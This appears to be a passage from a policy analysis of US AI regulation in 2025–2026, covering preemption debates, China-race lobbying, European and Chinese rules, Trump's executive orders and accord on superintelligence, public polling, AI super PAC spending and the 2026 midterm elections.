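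With a federal floor, the industry would also not get most of what it wanted, because companies would still have to follow every stricter state law. Someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. A state law might require incident reports within a day but no audits, making it tougher than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another.

None of this is law yet. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a December vote on a combined bill. At a public discussion on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

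Some members of Congress talk about superintelligence and want to stop it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, which METR thinks current systems already have. At least among these bills, those that explicitly raise concern about superintelligence also call for more regulation.

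### What the lobbyists said

Companies have combined the idea that AGI is near with the idea of a race against China more often than legislators have. The best example is OpenAI's (2025) submission to the White House in March 2025 for the government's AI Action Plan. On its first page, OpenAI says that American companies are approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That is the target date in China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI, which was not a plan to build AGI. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, with at least one in every policy proposal.

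OpenAI argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so they burden only one side. It asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of frontier models, and named SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed that bill six months earlier. In return, companies would work with federal testers "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The exchange would have replaced binding duties with a voluntary programme.

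The point about enforcement is partly right, because California would struggle to collect a fine from DeepSeek. But publishing a safety plan is a light burden, so it puts the companies that comply at only a small disadvantage. OpenAI also complained of 781 proposed state bills, but most such bills never pass. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025.

*OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI used the same submission to ask for freedom to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI said that Chinese developers probably had all that material already. If so, an American exemption might keep American companies level with Chinese ones, but authors would lose just as much whether or not anyone was close to AGI.

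Other lobbyists argued against state AI laws without mentioning AGI. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 warning that America was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Google also asked the White House to override what it called a chaotic patchwork of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget.

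CCIA has an economic argument for preemption that doesn't depend on competition with China. Its chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends almost entirely on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption, but it suggests that the industry would lobby for preemption even without a foreign rival.

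Four of the documents behind these disputes give a rough idea of who makes which argument:

| Document | Rival | AGI | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's veto message, 2024 | None | No | Size threshold, cost to innovation |
| OpenAI's submission, 2025 | China | Yes | Number of state bills, economic growth |
| Executive Order 14365, 2025 | "Adversaries" | No | Patchwork of laws, ideological bias, interstate commerce |
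| FRONTIER Act sponsors' statements, 2026 | "Adversaries", once | No | Catastrophic risk, patchwork of laws |

Four documents are a very small sample, and the people who wrote them may have believed things they didn't write down. A larger study could take all the congressional hearings on AI, or the more than 8,700 submissions on the Action Plan, and record for each one whether the speaker or writer invoked China, AGI or both, and which rule was at stake. That would show how often people make the argument, but not whether it persuades anyone. To learn that, researchers would need to find officials who changed their position after hearing it, and officials rarely admit that they have.

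Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That has not worked for preemption, which companies have sought from Congress without success since early 2025. It may work better for export controls. In November 2026 House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and its passage would mean that the race argument had produced a federal AI statute.

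### Europe, Britain and China

Fear of falling behind has changed the law more clearly in the European Union than in the United States. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The National Law Review summarises the changes.

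The European Commission wanted to make European companies more competitive, and its April 2025 plan set the goal of making Europe a global leader in AI. But Europe feared falling behind the United States at least as much as falling behind China. American officials were also pressing Europe to deregulate. Vice President Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". The Commission also had a more practical reason, since the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

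Concern about competitiveness was enough to delay the EU's law, and belief in AGI doesn't seem to have played a part. If it had, the EU would probably have relaxed its rules for the most capable models first. Instead, it postponed the rules for ordinary uses and kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

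Britain has no frontier AI law. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government's AI update of September 2026 lists no such bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding back partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If that is right, the American race argument can weaken regulation even in a country that isn't in the race, because its government wants to avoid friction with Washington. But ministers were also hoping for investment in data centres and were in a dispute with musicians and authors over copyright. Because the government hasn't published a bill, outsiders have little evidence of who stopped it.

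China has continued to add rules. Since September 2025 it has required companies to label AI-generated content. Rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some custom agents because of them. American lobbyists have these two companies, among others, in mind when they warn about Chinese competitors unburdened by regulation.

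The comparison has limits. Most Chinese rules cover model output and how chatbots interact with users. They do little about AI that escapes human control, and in 2025 Beijing dropped a comprehensive AI law from its legislative plan. An opponent of the FRONTIER Act could fairly say that ByteDance faces nothing like the act's independent verifiers. But Chinese chatbots still have to pass a security assessment like the one that delayed Baidu's, and no federal law requires American companies to undergo one.

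## Whether voters and legislatures have lost control over AI policy

Strict regulation and democratic oversight are separate things. Chinese chatbots must pass a government security assessment, but Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who run it. A president could also block a dangerous model in secret, which would be strict regulation without any oversight. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, weakened their AI Act in public, and voters who disliked the change could replace them. The public has control if people outside the executive can learn what it has decided and can change those decisions.

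Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable AI models, so federal policy in this area consists mostly of arrangements that President Trump made on his own in 2026.

### Arrangements without a statute

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, and nondisclosure terms protect what the companies hand over. The order creates no power to require licences, and nobody can sue to enforce it. Even so, the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considers it the administration's first direct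 involvement in testing frontier models before release.

The order is public, but the process is classified, so the public can't see how officials set the threshold or what the tests find. Some of this secrecy makes sense, since publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well on it. Secrecy about the scheme's rules is harder to justify. Officials finished the rules by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House wouldn't say whether it planned to publish them.

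Fear of losing the race seems to have weakened this order. Trump pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). That May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model instead of 30. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, so ordinary lobbying may explain the cut as well as fear of China does. Either way, no legislature voted on any of these figures.

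The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, fits on one page. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board to oversee both. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called the promises "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026), but they seem to have no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might still sue a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

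Courts could also make the Accord harder to carry out. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. This changes little about who controls AI policy, because statutes keep the old term until Congress amends them. In the same order, he gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence. In a poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred the new name.

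Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. At its first meeting it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

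An intelligence chief now leads the main federal body on AI, which fits O'Shaughnessy's warning about security bodies taking over AI policy. Trump has, however, told the Force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Clayton says Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", and he is considering requiring companies to report incidents. But El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the documents released by early October that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord.

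On 3 December, members of the Force met the six companies and agreed on dates, which the White House published. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have a board committee review its compliance.

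The Force's 120 days end around 1 February, so it will have to advise the president with almost no evidence on whether the Accord works. None of these commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

| Arrangement | What the public can see | What can stay private | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Text of the order | Tests, threshold, results | Nobody can make a developer take part |
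| Accord | Text, signatories, deadlines | Audits and board reviews | No outside body has been given the job |
| Renaming order | Text of the order | Little of importance | The president, within the executive branch |
| Super Intelligence Force | Members, task, accounts of meetings | Its report, unless the president releases it | No known powers over companies |

Congress still has its legal power over AI policy, although the oversight described in the table is weak. It could replace all four arrangements with a statute, and the next president could revoke the orders as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. Biden also governed AI largely without Congress, and his officials worried more about AGI than Trump's have, so presidents' habit of acting alone doesn't depend on belief in near-term AGI. It probably has more to do with how hard it is to pass a law.

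### What Americans say about safety and China

Few polls ask people to choose between safety and speed, and organisations with a stake in the answer paid for some of those that do. In 2024 TIME reported a survey of 1,040 Americans by the AI Policy Institute, a group that wants stricter rules. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI. The wording favoured the careful approach by saying it would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent could choose it out of fear of China.

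*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a better test. Change Research, a firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. Respondents didn't have to say how much of the lead they would give up, though, and a voter who would accept losing two months of it might not accept losing two years.

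A March 2026 poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors and writers, found that AI guardrails were more popular than American technological leadership over China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). This is weaker evidence because people can support both.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public cares strongly about staying ahead of China, and that public opinion and government policy agree for now. It also notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app on Apple's and Google's stores in early 2025, so the concern doesn't stop Americans from using Chinese AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm in late June 2026, when 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States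 to be the world's leader in developing AI. Three times as many Americans said China was more advanced as said the United States was, although many weren't sure. Support for regulation therefore can't rest on a general belief that America is safely ahead.

Support for regulation is strong when the question leaves out China. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 8% said "too much" and 26% said "about the right amount". The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports overwhelming opposition in both parties to federal preemption of state AI laws, based on three polls in 2025 of 1,000 to 2,000 voters each. The institute campaigns against preemption, but the Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that the opposition is real.

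The seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most carefully worded question: "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. The three countries with the highest support have very different AI laws, so public opinion alone doesn't explain how strict a country's rules are.

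### Whether talk of a race changes minds

To find out whether hearing about a race makes someone less willing to regulate, researchers have to give different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers, because a poll can't show this effect.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran with about 2,000 American adults in 2018. One group read a nationalist message about staying ahead in AI, another read about the risks of an arms race, a third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All the groups then rated two statements, one favouring more military investment in AI to avoid falling behind China, and the other favouring cooperation with China to avoid an arms race. Each statement mentioned a possible downside of the policy.

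Only the warning about an arms race had much effect, and it lowered support for military investment. Many people saw no conflict between investing and cooperating, and the researchers concluded that public warnings about an arms race have to explain the trade-off. On this evidence, a short nationalist message does little to make people want a race. But the researchers asked about military spending and diplomacy, not regulation, and they ran the experiment four years before ChatGPT.

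A newer experiment measured support for regulation, but its messages were about the environment rather than an AI race. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told some of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits and others about its environmental harms. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. A short text can therefore shift opinion on AI rules, at least immediately afterwards, so race messages might too.

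Neither study separates the effect of a race with China from the effect of believing that AGI is near. An experiment could do so with four groups, one told that China is close behind, one that AGI is three years away, one told both and one told neither. Participants would then say whether they supported a rule such as a 30-day test before release. If only the message about China lowered support, the critics would be wrong to blame the drop on belief in AGI. Even a clear result wouldn't show how officials respond, since they hear the argument from lobbyists over months. The 90-day review was dropped from the June order without anyone having to persuade the public.

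### What the AI industry's money bought

The industry could also influence Congress through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest devoted to AI was Leading the Future, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch in August 2025 and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz helped fund. It wanted a single national approach to regulation, which a spokesman said should help in "winning the race against China". Its main opponent, Public First, wanted stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $125 million and that Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

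Leading the Future planned advertisements about the economy and immigration, some of which wouldn't mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its strategists evidently didn't expect the race with China to win many votes. The tactic is a problem for oversight, since a voter who sees an advertisement on immigration doesn't learn that AI investors paid for it because of the candidate's views on AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that the network includes a nonprofit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

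| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published before the results of two of Leading the Future's races were known. Leading the Future had a higher success rate, about 85% against 59%, but this is poor evidence of influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

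The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and he lost. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side that spent less won. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, a Republican senator lost despite more than $4 million in support from the industry's network.

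By autumn, both networks had largely withdrawn from competitive races. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Few people vote in primaries, so money can count for more there, and the public pays less attention.

Public First helped elect two state legislators to Congress after the industry had fought their AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and its successor, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's original act. However, AI money funded the political networks on both sides, so their voters were not choosing freely between the industry and its critics.

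### What the midterms were about

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, which taken alone suggests that AI decided the election.

AI was probably not the deciding issue for most voters. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that only 23% called AI a "crucial" factor, while another 33% called it "major". In a separate Associated Press survey of about 100,000 voters, about a quarter called AI crucial, while about nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major (Boston 25 News, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*, 2026). About as many said the same of government corruption in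 CBS News' exit poll (2026). Voters could name as many factors as they liked, so the combined 56% for AI is low by comparison. When CBS made voters choose one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, so its answers do not distinguish people who feared superintelligence from people who feared higher electricity bills.

Most of the campaigning was about the second fear. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. They sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to a tally in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Another tracker listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading that night, with about a dozen uncounted. The measures ranged from bans to advisory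 votes. The near-unanimous result somewhat exaggerates national opposition, because such measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong, but 76% of voters in the NBC poll said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Kevin O'Leary, an investor who wants to build a nine-gigawatt data centre in Utah, had used the race argument against such opposition. He told CNN that the way to let China take over American democracy was to "just stop building data centers, it's that simple". The argument persuaded few voters in those ten states, if they heard it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes O'Leary as an example of how the industry uses China to justify an unpopular building programme.

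Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their work to AI and of rising energy prices. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted after attacking his votes for data-centre tax breaks. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data-centre permits as opposition grew. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on building data centres. Abbott's change of policy is good evidence that voters could still influence AI policy before they voted.

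But even data centres may not have made many voters switch parties. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. The president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm, and Trump's approval rating was 38%, inflation was 3.7% and the war with Iran was unpopular. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) called the vote "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI, but voters' own rankings of the issues support CBS's view.

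Concern about AGI directly explains very little of the result. A few winners raised the subject. William Lawrence, a new House member from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. The state's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, has proposed banning superintelligence. Their wins suggest that candidates can raise concerns about advanced AI as part of a campaign about power bills, but don't show that those concerns could have won an election without the issue of power bills.

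The votes may still affect how soon AGI arrives. Reuters cites an estimate that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. A moratorium there could delay AI companies more than a law on safety reports would, unless they built elsewhere. If it did, voters would have slowed the race for reasons unrelated to it.

### What the new Congress can see and change

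The incoming majorities plan extensive oversight. Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. Lawmakers have promised to investigate subjects including AI companies, chip sales, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House, according to Lau and colleagues. Most voters also want Congress to do more to check the presidency, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

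Oversight had begun to work before the new members arrived. On 7 November a New York Times investigation found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies, including some with ties to blacklisted firms, to buy or assemble equipment with Nvidia's H200 chips. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. The press and Congress had uncovered decisions that the executive made largely out of public view, and leaders of both parties then backed tighter limits. Democratic oversight thus pushed the government to compete harder with China, which few critics of the race have in mind when they ask for more oversight.

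Congress can investigate AI more easily than it can regulate it, because the president can veto a bill. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, although Clayton's interest in compulsory incident reports suggests that Trump might accept a narrow measure. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety and innovation has only a little over two dozen members.

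Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, said in October that a special House committee on AI was possible, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own powers. States may act sooner, since Democrats flipped six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

Congress could subpoena and publish the audits that companies promised under the Accord. The results of tests under the June order are harder to obtain because the tests are classified. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee could probably see the results, but they couldn't freely tell voters about them.
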